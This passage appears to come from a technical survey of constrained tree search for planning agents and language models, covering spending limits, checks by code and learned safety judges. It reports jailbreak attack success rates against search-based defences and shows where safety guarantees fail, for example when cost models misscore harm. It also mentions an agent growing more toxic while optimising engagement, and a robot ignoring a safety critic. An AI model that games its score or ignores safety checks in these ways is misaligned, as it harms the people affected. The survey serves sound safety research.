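In the last row, the search required safety to be certain under every belief that followed an observation, and it deleted every action that failed this requirement. Four in five runs still ended in a collision, so a tree can evidently produce a very unsafe agent even when every sampled outcome in it is safe.

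A value of $\delta$ below 1 also permits some risk at every step. In a navigation task with $\delta=0.8$, the robot collided in 18 of 50 runs in one setting and in 28 of 70 in another. As with the other methods, the safety check depends on the agent's model, so it is wrong if the model of the robot's motion or sensors is wrong.

The model must also rule out extreme events. If it gives every possible movement some tiny probability, a long enough search will sample a disaster after each action and delete every action. Zhitnikov and Indelman avoid this by limiting how far the robot can move in one step, which is reasonable because its motors are limited. An airline fare has no physical maximum, so the travel agent would again need a payment tool that refuses any charge above a stated amount.

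### Pruning too much and too little

In the puck task, the strictest setting prevented every collision, but the puck never reached the goal. Kurečka and colleagues note that an agent that never moves may be safe but achieves nothing. The same conflict appears outside tree search. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), low safety thresholds on a pole-balancing task produced no violations in any run, but the agent learned to reach very few of its goals. High thresholds improved coverage but were catastrophic for safety.

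Overly strict pruning can also lower the quality of the remaining plans. *TreeIRL* (2025), which describes a tree search for city driving, warns that a safety filter may leave trajectories that are too similar to one another, possibly with none that is both comfortable and quick. The risk is greater for a language model agent that proposes only a few actions at each step, because a filter can easily remove all the useful ones.

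If the critic's error has a known bound, the trade-off can be calculated. *Safe Score Matching* (2026), which trains control policies with a safety critic, proves that such a bound can serve as a safety margin. The same margin can be applied to a spending limit $d$. If no prediction is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, a search that prunes every branch with a predicted total cost above $d-\varepsilon$ never keeps one whose true expected cost exceeds $d$. But it may also prune good branches whose true expected cost lies between $d-2\varepsilon$ and $d$.

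With a limit of 1,000 dollars and an error of at most 100, the search would prune any trip with a predicted cost above 900 dollars. It could then lose acceptable trips with a true expected cost between 800 and 1,000 dollars. Without this 100-dollar margin, it could accept trips with a true expected cost of up to 1,100 dollars. *Safe Score Matching* sets the margin to zero in its experiments, which risks exceeding the limit. In practice, a reliable value for $\varepsilon$ is hard to find, and neither C-MCTS nor ConstrainedZero provides one.

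The search also needs a rule for what to do when it has pruned every action. In one of Zhitnikov and Indelman's navigation tests, the search pruned even standing still, because the belief still contained particles in which the robot had already hit an obstacle. Removing those particles solved the problem, since a robot that is still operating cannot have crashed.

Sometimes there is no safe way to complete the task. ConstrainedZero then raises its threshold and takes the least risky action it has found. Zhitnikov and Indelman would rather have the robot conclude that it cannot reach the goal and do nothing. For a travel-booking agent with a strict budget, the equivalent is to report that no trip fits, and the tree must include that report as an action.

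## Language model search with rules and budgets checked by code

In test problems such as Rocksample, the planner chooses from a short, fixed list of actions, and a fast simulator returns the result of each one. A language model agent instead writes its own actions, such as searching for flights on Tuesday or searching for flights on Wednesday, and it can write any number of them. The search can therefore consider only the few actions that the model proposes at each node. If all of them break the limit, the search has no allowed action to choose at that node, even if its cost estimates are good.

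*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives these free-form actions as one reason MCTS suits tool-using agents badly. Another is that simulation is slow, because every step needs at least one call to a language model. The agent may also not know the total cost before it acts. For example, a fare-data service might charge a known 6 dollars per query, but the agent can't tell how many queries it will need, because it retries after a useless answer.

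### How many simulations a search can afford

Lee and colleagues ran CC-POMCP on Rocksample with up to about a million simulations. Kurečka and colleagues ran T-UCT with a few hundred to about a thousand simulations per step in their main tests. By contrast, Zhang and Liu (2025) report in *Cost-Augmented Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Planning* that CATS, a tree search guided by a language model, needed an average of between 1.00 and 4.35 iterations to find a valid plan.

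These numbers measure different things, so they don't show that a language model makes search thousands of times more efficient. The CATS averages exclude problems it failed to solve, and the count stops at the first valid plan. CC-POMCP must estimate average costs over random outcomes, which is harder. The comparison does show that language model searches can't rely on many repeated simulations. If each simulation took one second-long call, a million would take more than 11 days.

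Methods that learn about cost by averaging have few samples to average at this scale. In the earlier two-action example, CC-POMCP needed eight updates before it stopped recommending the unapproved purchase, even with perfect cost estimates. Four samples will also usually miss an overcharge that occurs in 5 per cent of runs.

A check written in code doesn't need to be repeated. If a program knows the balance and the price, it can determine with one subtraction whether a purchase fits the budget, even on the first visit to a node. Much of the work on constrained search with language models therefore uses code to enforce limits on what the model proposes.

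### CATS and its remaining budget

CATS builds on RAP, the 2023 system that introduced MCTS for language model reasoning. Each simulation starts with the full budget and subtracts the cost of each action as it moves down the tree. The search stores a separate value estimate for each combination of state, action and remaining budget, so the same action can have a different value when less money is left. It stops following a path once the remaining budget falls below zero.

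The language model proposes actions and rates how likely each one is to be a good next step, in words from "Impossible" to "Almost Certain". CATS converts these ratings to numbers between 0.01 and 1. A plan that reaches the goal scores 100 minus its total cost, so cheaper plans score higher even when the budget allows expensive ones.

The published pseudocode has two gaps. It subtracts costs while the search moves through existing nodes, but not while the search extends a path beyond them. It also checks the remaining budget only between actions, so a plan's final action can exceed the budget without stopping the path. The evaluation accepted only plans that reached the goal within the budget, and a deployed agent would need to check a plan's total cost in the same way before acting.

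Zhang and Liu tested CATS on Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks. Picking up a block from the table or putting one down costs 1, unstacking costs 2 and stacking costs 3, so plans of equal length can have different total costs. In one of their examples, two six-step plans reach the same arrangement, but one costs 14 because it sets a block aside on another block, while the other costs 11 because it sets that block on the table.

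A tight budget equals the cost of the cheapest possible plan, and a loose budget is somewhat higher. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, grouped by the minimum number of steps needed to solve them. Zhang and Liu do not report results for CATS with Claude under an unlimited budget.

| Budget and length | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 | CATS with GPT-4.1 | CATS with Claude 3.7 |
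|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight, 6 steps | 2 | 2 | 2 | 71 | 73 |
| Tight, 12 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Loose, 6 steps | 38 | 18 | 27 | 72 | 59 |
| Loose, 12 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| None, 6 steps | 84 | 40 | 91 | 76 | – |
| None, 12 steps | 95 | 36 | 61 | 4 | – |

The search makes a very large difference on six-step problems with a tight budget. Without it, the models could often find a plan, but seldom the cheapest one. When DeepSeek-R1 was given no budget, its successful plans cost roughly 16 per cent more than necessary, which is enough to fail every test with a tight budget.

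On 12-step problems, CATS solved only two or three of the 46 cases under each budget, while plain DeepSeek-R1 solved 95 per cent when cost did not matter. Zhang and Liu attribute CATS's weaker results without a budget limit to its preference for low-cost plans. But its success rate on these problems was about the same whether the budget was tight or unlimited, so the search probably had trouble reaching 12 steps at all.

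CATS also has to recognize when no plan fits the budget. Zhang and Liu report that it does so reliably, because the language model then rates every next action "Impossible". This rating is the model's judgement, not a proof by code. Zhang and Liu give no success rate for CATS on impossible tasks. Plain GPT-4.1 recognized 95 per cent of impossible six-step tasks and 73 per cent of impossible 12-step ones. A model that called every task impossible would score 100 per cent, so these figures mean little without knowing how often the model wrongly calls solvable tasks impossible.

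The test was easier than most agent tasks in two ways. PDDLGym, a program that simulates planning problems exactly, supplied the result of every action, so the language model never had to predict it. The problems also had at most five blocks, and ordinary code could already solve all of them, since Zhang and Liu found the optimal plans by exhaustive search. The language models date from early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the columns for plain models are weak evidence of how a current model would perform.

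### A money budget for tool calls

Liu and colleagues studied a problem closer to the travel agent's, in which agents answer questions by calling paid tools. Each tool has a known price per call but may return something useless. The 765 test tasks come from StableToolBench, a collection of tool-use problems. The tool prices are invented and range from 5 to 50, and each task has a budget of 50. A run that goes over budget gets no credit, even if its answer is right.

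Their system, INTENT, replaces the search tree with one simulated future for each proposed action. A trained model plays the part of the tools and returns a satisfactory result every time, which reveals the calls that the agent currently plans to make. A second predictor estimates the probability $\rho_k$ that planned call $k$ will really satisfy the agent. If the agent retries until it succeeds and each attempt is independent, the expected number of attempts is $1/\rho_k$. INTENT allows the next call only if its own price fits the remaining budget $B_t$ and

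$$\gamma\sum_k \frac{c_k}{\rho_k}\le B_t,$$

where $c_k$ is the price of call $k$ and $\gamma$ sets the degree of caution. Suppose the travel agent plans a 6-dollar fare query that works half the time and a 20-dollar visa report that works four times in five. With $\gamma=1$, the estimate is $12+25=37$ dollars, so a 50-dollar budget allows the query. If the estimate is too high, INTENT blocks the call and shows the agent its own planned calls and their chances of success, so that it can plan again.

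The table gives the percentage of runs that stayed within budget, followed by the percentage of tasks solved.

| Method | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| No price information | 34.5 / 19.1 | 24.7 / 18.1 |
| Prices and spending in the prompt | 67.2 / 30.9 | 87.6 / 48.5 |
| Depth-first search with pruning | 100 / 44.9 | 100 / 57.2 |
| One random simulated future | 100 / 58.9 | 100 / 71.4 |
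| INTENT | 100 / 63.8 | 100 / 76.0 |

Telling the model about the budget was not enough to prevent overspending. Even GPT-5 nano, a small reasoning model, overspent in about one run out of eight. The three methods that block calls all kept every run within budget, as they should when prices are known. Simulating futures helped the agent avoid wasting money early and so finish more tasks within the budget, but it did not make the limit any stricter.

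The formula would be a poor safeguard because it estimates an average cost, and a string of failed queries can cost far more. The hard limit comes from comparing the next price with the remaining budget. Liu and colleagues argue that MCTS is too slow for such agents, but they did not measure this, since they left MCTS out of their main comparison.

### Constraints that the model writes itself

CATS and INTENT receive their limits as numbers, but users often state limits in ordinary language. *Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model to turn these into tests that code can run. The model reads the user's strategy and writes a list of pairs, each with an intention in plain words and a constraint in a fixed format. For the board game Risk, the intention might be to strengthen a border, and the constraint to place five troops on a particular territory.

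The function $\kappa$ encodes the constraint, returning 1 for an action that satisfies it and 0 otherwise. The search runs one simulation for each constraint on the list. When a simulation reaches a leaf, the model proposes several actions, and the search adds only those with $\kappa(a)=1$ to the tree. C-MCTS also prunes at this point, but it uses a learned prediction instead of a rule.

If no proposal passes, the published algorithm applies a second test to the same proposals and expands those that meet it, so an action that failed its constraint may still enter the tree. When the search ends, another check removes unsupported actions from the finished plan without replacing them, so the plan may be incomplete. For example, a travel plan could lose its hotel booking and still keep to the spending cap. For a hard constraint, it would be safer to close a branch when no proposal passes and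 ask the user if every branch closes.

The design also suits instructions better than prohibitions. Each simulation checks new actions against one constraint from the list, which works when the constraints describe successive troop placements. The travel agent's ticket rule applies to every purchase, so the search would have to check it in every simulation.

In the Risk tests, a Python program checks the finished plan against the rules. In the tests on computer-aided design and arithmetic, language models do the final check, so those results are not evidence about checks by code.

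Alrashedy and colleagues measured plan quality in Risk by how far troops would have to move to match a placement chosen by a person. With GPT-5.2, the distance was 0.54 for their method, 0.79 for ordinary MCTS and 0.58 for a plain prompt without search. The pattern was similar for the other five models. Ordinary MCTS therefore did worse than no search, and adding constraints made it modestly better than no search. With GPT-4.1 on the other benchmarks, the method beat ordinary MCTS by about one percentage point in design and mathematics and by five points on graduate-level science questions. None of these scores measures how often a plan broke a rule. In a smaller test, checking constraints during the search gave better placements than filtering afterwards.

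Alrashedy and colleagues tested how errors in the model's constraints affect plans by changing the troop numbers in 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the constraints for 100 Risk examples. Plan quality declined gradually, and they conclude that the method is robust to moderate errors. Such errors may be tolerable in a board game, where a plan with a few misplaced troops is still mostly right, but they are more serious in a spending cap. If the model writes 10,000 dollars where the user said 1,000, the search will accept plans that cost up to ten times the user's limit. The test changed only numbers and did not cover constraints that the model leaves out.

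It is hard to say how often models get such rules wrong, but Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, found that adding a one-sentence constraint to planning problems often halved the share of correct plans. They added a constraint in ordinary language to each of 200 problems, such as a requirement to move the yellow block immediately after the red one. Four open models either planned directly or translated the problem into a formal language for a solver, and the drop occurred with both approaches.

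This drop overstates the danger from wrong rules because it includes programs that failed to run, and a program that crashes doesn't let a bad plan through. Constraints also make some problems harder even when the rule is right. Asking the model to write the program first and then edit it to add the constraint helped in some cases but not others.

### Searching with a formal model of actions

One of the formal languages in those tests was the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL model describes each action by its preconditions, which must hold before the action, and by the facts that it adds or deletes. If a state $s$ is a set of facts, the permitted actions and the next state are

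$$\mathcal{A}(s)=\{a:\ \mathrm{pre}(a)\subseteq s\},\qquad T(s,a)=(s\setminus\mathrm{del}(a))\cup\mathrm{add}(a).$$

The travel agent's ticket rule fits this format. The traveller's approval of a non-refundable fare would be a precondition for buying it, and only a reply from the traveller could add that approval to the state.

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses a PDDL model to control which tokens (words or pieces of words) a language model can write. Before each token, the system lists the actions that are possible in the current state, works out which tokens could continue one of them, and sets the probability of every other token to zero. If the traveller has not approved a fare, the language model can't finish writing the command to buy it. When an action is complete, the PDDL model updates the state, which changes the list of possible actions.

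This prevents impossible steps, but the resulting plan may still fail to reach the goal. A tree search over tokens therefore looks for plans that reach it. Each node holds the current state and the action written so far. The selection rule combines the usual value estimate with the language model's probability for each token. A standard planning formula scores finished plans by how far they are from the goal, so the search needs no learned evaluator to score them.

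Albinhassan and colleagues tested the system on two household-task simulators, with 200 tasks in VirtualHome and 134 in ALFWorld. A vision-language model first explores the rooms and records what it finds, and the planner works from that record. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model.

| Planner | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely tokens, no restriction | 61.0 | 15.4 |
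| Most likely tokens, permitted actions only | 98.5 | 32.3 |
| MCTS, no restriction | 99.0 | 29.2 |
| MCTS, permitted actions only | 99.0 | 95.5 |

VirtualHome's tasks are short enough that the language model solved nearly all of them with either search or the restriction to actions possible under the PDDL model. In ALFWorld, where successful plans ran to as many as 30 actions, neither helped much alone. With only the restriction, every step in a plan was possible under the PDDL model, but about two-thirds of the plans still failed. Search alone did no better, probably because it used much of its computation on plans that could never run. MCTS with the restriction also generated up to a third fewer tokens than MCTS without it.

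The system guarantees that every action it writes is possible under the PDDL model. Beginning with the starting state, it chooses an action from the list permitted in the current state, then uses the PDDL model to compute the next state. The guarantee holds in the household only if the PDDL model describes the actions correctly and the recorded starting state is accurate. The search is also asymptotically guaranteed to find a plan if the tree contains one, but this guarantee doesn't apply to a fixed number of simulations.

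The failures show that the starting state matters. In ALFWorld, 4.5 per cent of tasks failed because the agent recorded the scene wrongly or incompletely, and only 1.0 per cent failed after it recorded a usable state. In a typical error, the agent missed a fork that blended into a tabletop.

Most preconditions in these simulators describe what is physically possible, such as opening a fridge before taking something out. Breaking one only makes the action fail, so the results don't measure compliance with a ban. The same mechanism could enforce a ban, or a spending cap if the state included the total spent so far. A booking agent would also have to update its state during the run. The household planner writes its whole plan in advance and assumes each action has one known result, which is a poor assumption for airline fares.

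### Limits on tokens and tool calls

Some budgets limit the search itself. A company might allow an agent 10,000 tokens and 20 tool calls per request to control running costs. Such a limit doesn't make the agent's behaviour safer, since a search that uses only 500 tokens can still choose a ticket that the rules forbid.

When CATS abandons a branch and returns to the root, its budget resets to the starting amount because the spending was only simulated. Tokens and tool calls, however, add up across all branches, including abandoned ones. So does money if the search makes real payments while it explores. For example, a travel-booking agent that buys a fare report on each of three branches has paid for all three, whichever trip it books.

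Code can count tool calls exactly before they are made, but it can count the tokens in a model's answer only after the model has written it. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates how many tokens each step will use, then subtracts the actual number from the budget afterwards. In the paper's tests, any run that exceeded its cap on tool calls or tokens counted as a failure, but this rule does not prevent a run from exceeding the cap.

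*Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki, 2026) presents BG-MCTS, an algorithm with a similar gap. It checks that some of the token budget is left before it expands a node. With 9,990 of 10,000 tokens used, it would start another expansion and could exceed the limit by almost the length of the new text. Capping each answer at the number of tokens left would close the gap. The count also covers only the text generated during expansion, so a budget for the whole system would have to add the work of the reward model that scores the nodes.

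BG-MCTS mainly aims to spend the budget well. It tracks the unused share, $\rho=1-C_{\text{used}}/B$, where $C_{\text{used}}$ is the number of tokens used and $B$ is the budget. It multiplies the bonus for rarely tried branches by $\rho$, so the search explores widely at first and stops opening new branches near the end. A second adjustment increasingly favours deeper nodes, which are closer to a complete answer. On a set of hard mathematics problems with the small model Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy over three budgets was 43.4 per cent, compared with 39.0 for ordinary MCTS. Sampling many separate answers scored 42.7, so the budget-aware tree had only a small advantage here.

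*Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) describes a similar search with limits on both tool calls and tokens. It calculates the share of each that is left and uses the smaller share. An agent with 80 per cent of its tokens but only 2 of its 10 tool calls therefore acts as if 20 per cent of its budget remains. When the share is high, the search picks nodes roughly in proportion to their estimated value, and as the share falls it concentrates on those with the highest estimates.

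Fang and colleagues extend this method to score each possible step by its estimated value per unit of budget. They compared the two methods on four sets of questions that require several facts, with a cap of 2 tool calls and 300 tokens. With Qwen3-32B, their method raised the average score for word overlap with the correct answer from 0.41 to 0.52, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gains were smaller in another comparison in the same paper, at 6 to 18 per cent. Removing the penalty for further searching when the budget is low reduced the score to 0.38, the largest drop from any single change.

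These adjustments affect how the search uses its tokens and calls, but a hard limit still requires a counter that blocks the next call once the budget runs out.

### What a check by code guarantees

If code checks every real action against a rule $\kappa$ just before the agent takes it, using a recorded state $\hat{s}$, then every action the agent takes satisfies $\kappa(\hat{s},a)=1$. For a spending cap, the check can be McMahan and Zhu's test, which uses the highest possible price of the next purchase. If code applies this test before every payment, no run can exceed the cap, regardless of the quality of the language model's proposals, the accuracy of the search's value estimates, or the number of simulations.

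A check inside the tree is weaker than one at the moment of payment, because it covers only the planned action. If the fare changes between the search and the payment, the price that passed the check is out of date. The check inside the tree still helps the agent find a good plan within the rules, but the agent needs both checks.

The guarantee applies only to the rule as written, so in *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) a person approves each rule before a robot uses it. A language model translates the English instruction into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. An expert then checks the formula, which is easier than writing it from scratch. One rule in the paper forbids picking up a pie until the fish is in the fridge. The travel agent's ticket rule has the same form, with approval as the condition that must be met first.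 Expert review would be impractical if every request needed a new set of rules, but a company's ticket policy seldom changes.

Their monitor converts the formula into an automaton, a small program that tracks the agent's progress on each rule. The monitor rejects an action if the rule could no longer be satisfied afterwards. The automaton also tracks tasks that the agent must complete before it finishes, such as closing a fridge it has opened. It represents only the logic of the rule, so if the fridge door jams, it still shows a way to comply that the robot can't use.

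The recorded state must also be correct about every fact the rule mentions. Yang and colleagues assume perfect knowledge of these facts and of what each action does. In their household tests, the simulator supplied the locations and states of objects. A booking agent would often have to read the facts from a web page. If a language model reads the fare conditions and wrongly records a ticket as refundable, the code will approve the purchase.

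Some rules can't be checked by looking up a fact. A company might tell its agent to avoid hotels in unsafe areas, but no field on a booking site settles whether an area is safe.

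## Language model search with constraints judged by learned models

Some constraints require judgement, such as avoiding hotels in unsafe areas or answers that cause harm. A search can still apply them if a trained model scores how harmful each candidate is. The search can then track how much of the allowed total score remains, or prune branches, as before. This limits the model's score, which may differ from the actual harm.

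### A safety budget for generated text

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a model that answers questions. Its system, InferenceGuard, searches over possible answers without changing the model's weights. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token. One trained model scores how unsafe partial answers are, and another scores how helpful the answer is.

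The method extends *Sauté RL* to language models by adding the remaining safety budget $z_t$ to the state. The budget starts at the limit $d$, and the usual update subtracts the safety cost of each new token, then divides the result by the discount factor. The next budget depends only on the current budget, the text so far and the new token, so the search can treat it as part of the state. Ji and colleagues assume that safety costs are never negative, so a budget cannot recover once it has run out.

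The search minimizes a task cost, which is the helpfulness score with its sign reversed. Once the budget runs out, a penalty replaces that cost:

$$\tilde{c}_t=\begin{cases}c_{\text{task}} & \text{if } z_t>0\\ n & \text{if } z_t\le 0.\end{cases}$$

If $n$ is large enough, any answer that exhausts its budget ranks below every answer that does not. The search can then minimize $\tilde{c}$ without a separate constraint or a Lagrange multiplier. Suppose the budget is 10, there is no discounting, and three sentences have costs of 2, 3 and 4. One unit remains, so a fourth sentence with a cost of 3 would trigger the penalty.

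A partial answer can be within budget but likely to exceed it later. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a critic with about 0.7 billion parameters to estimate the finished answer's task cost and the probability that it will be within budget. The critic's inputs are the remaining budget and the language model's internal representations, which the model already computes as it writes. Its training data came from five answers per prompt by the unmodified model, so it predicts what happens if that model continues without search.

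With the critic, the search works as follows:

1. It samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens each from the partial answers it has kept.
2. It gives the penalty $n$ to any continuation that has exhausted its budget, or that the critic considers unlikely to finish within it.
3. It ranks the others by task cost and keeps the best quarter of the batch.
4. If every continuation receives the penalty, it samples a second batch and avoids tokens that appeared at the same positions in the failed one.
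5. It repeats these steps up to a length of 128 tokens, then returns the best answer.

InferenceGuard's published algorithm keeps the second batch even if all of it fails, so it can return an answer that its own cost model scores as over budget. A standard refusal written in advance would be a safer fallback.

### What the guarantee requires

The main theorem assumes an infinite penalty for exceeding the safety budget. If a policy minimizes the expected total modified cost, and that minimum is finite, then the policy stays within the budget with probability 1, because any positive probability of exceeding it would make the expected cost infinite.

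A second theorem connects this result to the critic's inputs. It shows that the lowest achievable cost rises towards the infinite-penalty value as $n$ grows, and that a policy computed from the internal representations is also optimal for the text itself. The theorem assumes that costs are bounded and nonnegative, that costs and transitions satisfy continuity conditions, and that the representations preserve everything relevant to cost.

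The guarantee means that answers are safe only if the cost model is also correct. The theorem holds for any nonnegative cost function, including a wrong one. If the cost model gives a harmful answer a cost of 0, that answer satisfies the constraint.

Three further conditions are in doubt in practice. Some answer within the budget must exist, and the policy must be exactly optimal, which a search over 128 sampled continuations cannot ensure. Safety costs must never be negative, but many of the average costs Ji and colleagues report are, the lowest being −4.21. If the search used such scores without raising them to zero, harmless sentences could restore budget that a harmful one had used.

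An "almost surely" guarantee also means less for text generation than for an agent that books flights. Fares can vary randomly, but the total cost of a text answer is fixed once the search has chosen it. The hard part is measuring that cost correctly and finding a helpful answer within the limit.

### How often InferenceGuard exceeded its budget

Ji and colleagues tested two models with 7 billion parameters: Alpaca, which had no safety training, and Beaver, which did. They took prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with 3,400 test examples, and set the budget at 10. Best-of-N sampling generates $N$ complete answers and picks the best one, while beam search keeps several partial answers and extends them in parallel. They tested each method with a fixed penalty on cost and with InferenceGuard's budget tracking. The table gives the percentage of answers over budget and the average helpfulness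 score, using the largest $N$ tested for each baseline.

| Method | Alpaca, over budget | Alpaca, helpfulness | Beaver, over budget | Beaver, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 70.5 | 6.15 | 24.1 | 5.83 |
| Best-of-N, fixed penalty | 47.8 | 6.04 | 14.2 | 6.61 |
| Best-of-N, tracked budget | 34.3 | 7.78 | 2.2 | 9.01 |
| Beam search, fixed penalty | 47.6 | 6.69 | 12.7 | 8.63 |
| Beam search, tracked budget | 38.2 | 8.69 | 2.6 | 10.31 |
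| InferenceGuard, no critic | 11.9 | 7.08 | 0.3 | 10.26 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 9.0 | 6.81 | 0.0 | 10.27 |

Tracking the budget helped both baselines, though a penalty that adjusted during the search might have narrowed the gap. On Alpaca, much of InferenceGuard's further advantage probably came from the second batch. Beam search with a tracked budget and the same 128 continuations exceeded the limit in 41.1 per cent of answers, compared with 11.9 per cent for InferenceGuard without its critic. The full method increased the time per answer from about 1 second without search to 71 seconds on Alpaca and 39 on Beaver.

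The 9 per cent violation rate on Alpaca shows how far a practical search can fall short of the theorem. The zero on Beaver is harder to interpret, because Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to train the critic, guide the search and count violations. The zero means only that this model scored every answer as within the budget.

An answer with almost no content can easily stay within a safety budget, as another baseline shows. ARGS, a method that chooses one token at a time, exceeded the budget on Beaver in 1.6 per cent of answers when the cost model guided it, but its average helpfulness was 0.01 and the published examples are ungrammatical fragments.

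### Scoring many next tokens in one call

InferenceGuard limits its use of the cost model by scoring blocks of 32 tokens, which takes far fewer calls than comparing individual tokens. *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the extra calls in a token-by-token search can cancel out the benefit of searching.

One experiment tested sampling and search methods as defences against a jailbreak, an attempt to get a harmful answer from a model despite its safety training. The model under attack was Llama 3 8B, and a smaller model, Llama Guard 3 1B, scored the safety of partial or complete answers. When the defences used about 90 trillion arithmetic operations per answer, the attack succeeded roughly 50 per cent of the time against best-of-N sampling, 70 per cent against beam search and 80 per cent against MCTS.

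Best-of-N needs one safety score for each finished answer. A tree search that considers ten possible next tokens normally needs ten scores to choose each token. When Qiu and colleagues raised the number of tokens explored at each node of their beam search from two to four, the share of attacks that got through fell from 78 to 56 per cent, but the computation grew from 122 to 320 trillion operations.

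They conclude that more exploration makes the search less efficient, but this depends partly on how they measure efficiency. They take the logarithm of a chosen computing limit divided by the computation used, then divide the result by the attack success rate. Exploring two tokens scores higher than exploring four with their limit of 500 trillion operations, but lower with a limit of 5,000 trillion. The advantage of best-of-N at equal computation does not depend on the limit.

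Their remedy, Saffron-1, changes the scorer. An ordinary reward model $R$ takes a text and returns one number. The new model $M$ takes a text $s$ and returns a separate number for every token that could follow it, trained so that

$$M(s)_a\approx R(sa),$$

where $sa$ is the text with token $a$ added. With 32 partial answers and ten plausible next tokens for each, the search needs 32 calls instead of 320. It keeps the 32 extensions with the highest predicted safety. The language model still decides which tokens are plausible, which helps to keep the text coherent.

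To train $M$, Qiu and colleagues used Llama Guard to produce about 4 million safety scores for the beginnings of existing texts. Each text has only one next token at each position, so training corrects only the prediction for that token. After training, most predictions were within 1 point of Llama Guard's score, on a scale from about −10 to 10.

Some tokens, including many non-English ones, never appear in the training texts. Qiu and colleagues prove that training never changes the bias term in the prediction for such a token. The search might then choose the token because of a meaningless high score. Saffron-1 therefore sets the score of every unseen token to $-\infty$, which removes it from the search.

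This restriction applies to tokens regardless of context. A common word passes even if it never appears in a similar sentence in the training texts, so the prediction may still be unreliable. The restriction also makes it harder to answer in languages that the training texts do not cover.

The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on two sets of harmful requests, with answers of at most 32 tokens and the same computing budget for every defence.

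| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0 | 89.7 |
| MCTS | 43.5 | 79.4 |
| Beam search | 41.5 | 75.8 |
| Best-of-N | 28.5 | 58.2 |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5 | 40.9 |

Saffron-1 was the best defence per unit of computation. On HEx-PHI, widening the search from 1 to 64 partial answers cut the attack success rate from 82.7 to 33.6 per cent.

Saffron-1 picks the extensions with the best safety scores but sets no minimum score that an answer must reach. It therefore does not impose a hard constraint even on its own scores, and it still returns an answer if all the candidates are harmful.

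### An agent that judges its own actions

When an agent acts in the world, the judge has to predict or observe what each action does. In *SafeBranch*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested a simple search of this kind on simulated household robots. For example, a robot might have to put food on a plate, but wipe the plate first and close the fridge afterwards.

At each step, a vision-language model (one that reads images as well as text) proposes two actions. The simulator saves its state, carries out one action and shows the result to the same model, which rates its safety from 0 to 1. The simulator then restores the saved state and repeats this with the other action. The robot takes the action with the higher rating.

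The table compares this one-step lookahead with the model acting alone, the model checking each of its actions before taking it, and GPT-4o serving as a separate critic. Qwen3-VL-32B chose the actions in all four versions. Each entry gives the percentage of tasks completed, then the percentage completed safely.

| Method | Original tasks (32) | Extra object in the scene (147) | New target object (138) |
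|---|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | 65.6 / 3.1 | 89.9 / 5.1 | 80.3 / 4.8 |
| Self-check | 60.7 / 7.1 | 69.3 / 5.3 | 65.1 / 8.2 |
| One-step lookahead | 21.9 / 0.0 | 24.4 / 6.1 | 13.3 / 4.4 |
| GPT-4o critic | 65.6 / 40.6 | 76.2 / 52.4 | 72.3 / 61.6 |

Lookahead cut task completion by at least two-thirds without a clear gain in safety. On the original tasks, it also reduced the share of individual safety requirements the robot met, from 27.3 to 9.4 per cent. Each decision took 24 to 30 seconds and each task 10 to 12 minutes, mostly because of calls to the model.

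The selection rule explains some of this. It takes the action with the higher safety rating and ignores progress on the task, so it can choose a harmless but useless action every time. Some hazards also don't show up within a single step. Leaving a stove on while the food cooks is correct, and it becomes a violation only if the robot finishes without turning the stove off.

Lee, Jeong and colleagues present the baseline as an example of search-based planning and cite C-MCTS among its sources. However, C-MCTS trains a cost predictor in an accurate simulator and searches many steps ahead, so these results are weak evidence about how it would perform. They do suggest that a model with poor judgement about safety gains little from rating its own actions. The safe completion scores of 0.0 and 3.1 per cent on the 32 original tasks differ by only one task, so they are effectively the same.

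The GPT-4o critic did much better, but it had the advantage that the benchmark's own coded safety rules triggered its interventions, so the comparison does not isolate the quality of the judge. The critic also explained what was wrong and let the robot try again. But even a correct judgement did not enforce the constraint, because the robot could ignore it. In 34 of the 46 unsafe runs in scenes with an extra object, GPT-4o named the missing clean-up step and the robot left it out again.

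### Constraints that the agent writes for itself

In the systems above, developers decide what the judge should look for. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the language model work out the constraints itself. It addresses the risk that an agent becomes more harmful as it repeatedly revises its behaviour to improve a score. For example, an agent that rewrites posts to increase engagement may make them more toxic.

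Before a task starts, LCO asks the model to list three to five safety constraints, such as a rule against deleting protected files, and adds them to the user's instructions. At each step, the agent samples several candidate actions and a judge scores their safety. The model combines pairs of high-scoring candidates and rewrites low-scoring ones. GPT-4o then selects one action from the enlarged set. If every candidate violates the constraints, the agent is supposed to stop.

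That final rule is the closest LCO comes to a hard constraint. But the published prompt for social media posts forbids the judge from choosing "None" or an apology, so LCO has to return a post even when all the candidates are harmful.

Wan and colleagues tested agents in ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the tools, and used GPT-4 to count the runs with unsafe behaviour. The table gives the percentage of unsafe runs. The self-check has the model judge whether its own action is safe, and the safety-first prompt instructs the model to put safety above helpfulness.

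| Agent | No defence | Self-check | Safety-first prompt | LCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
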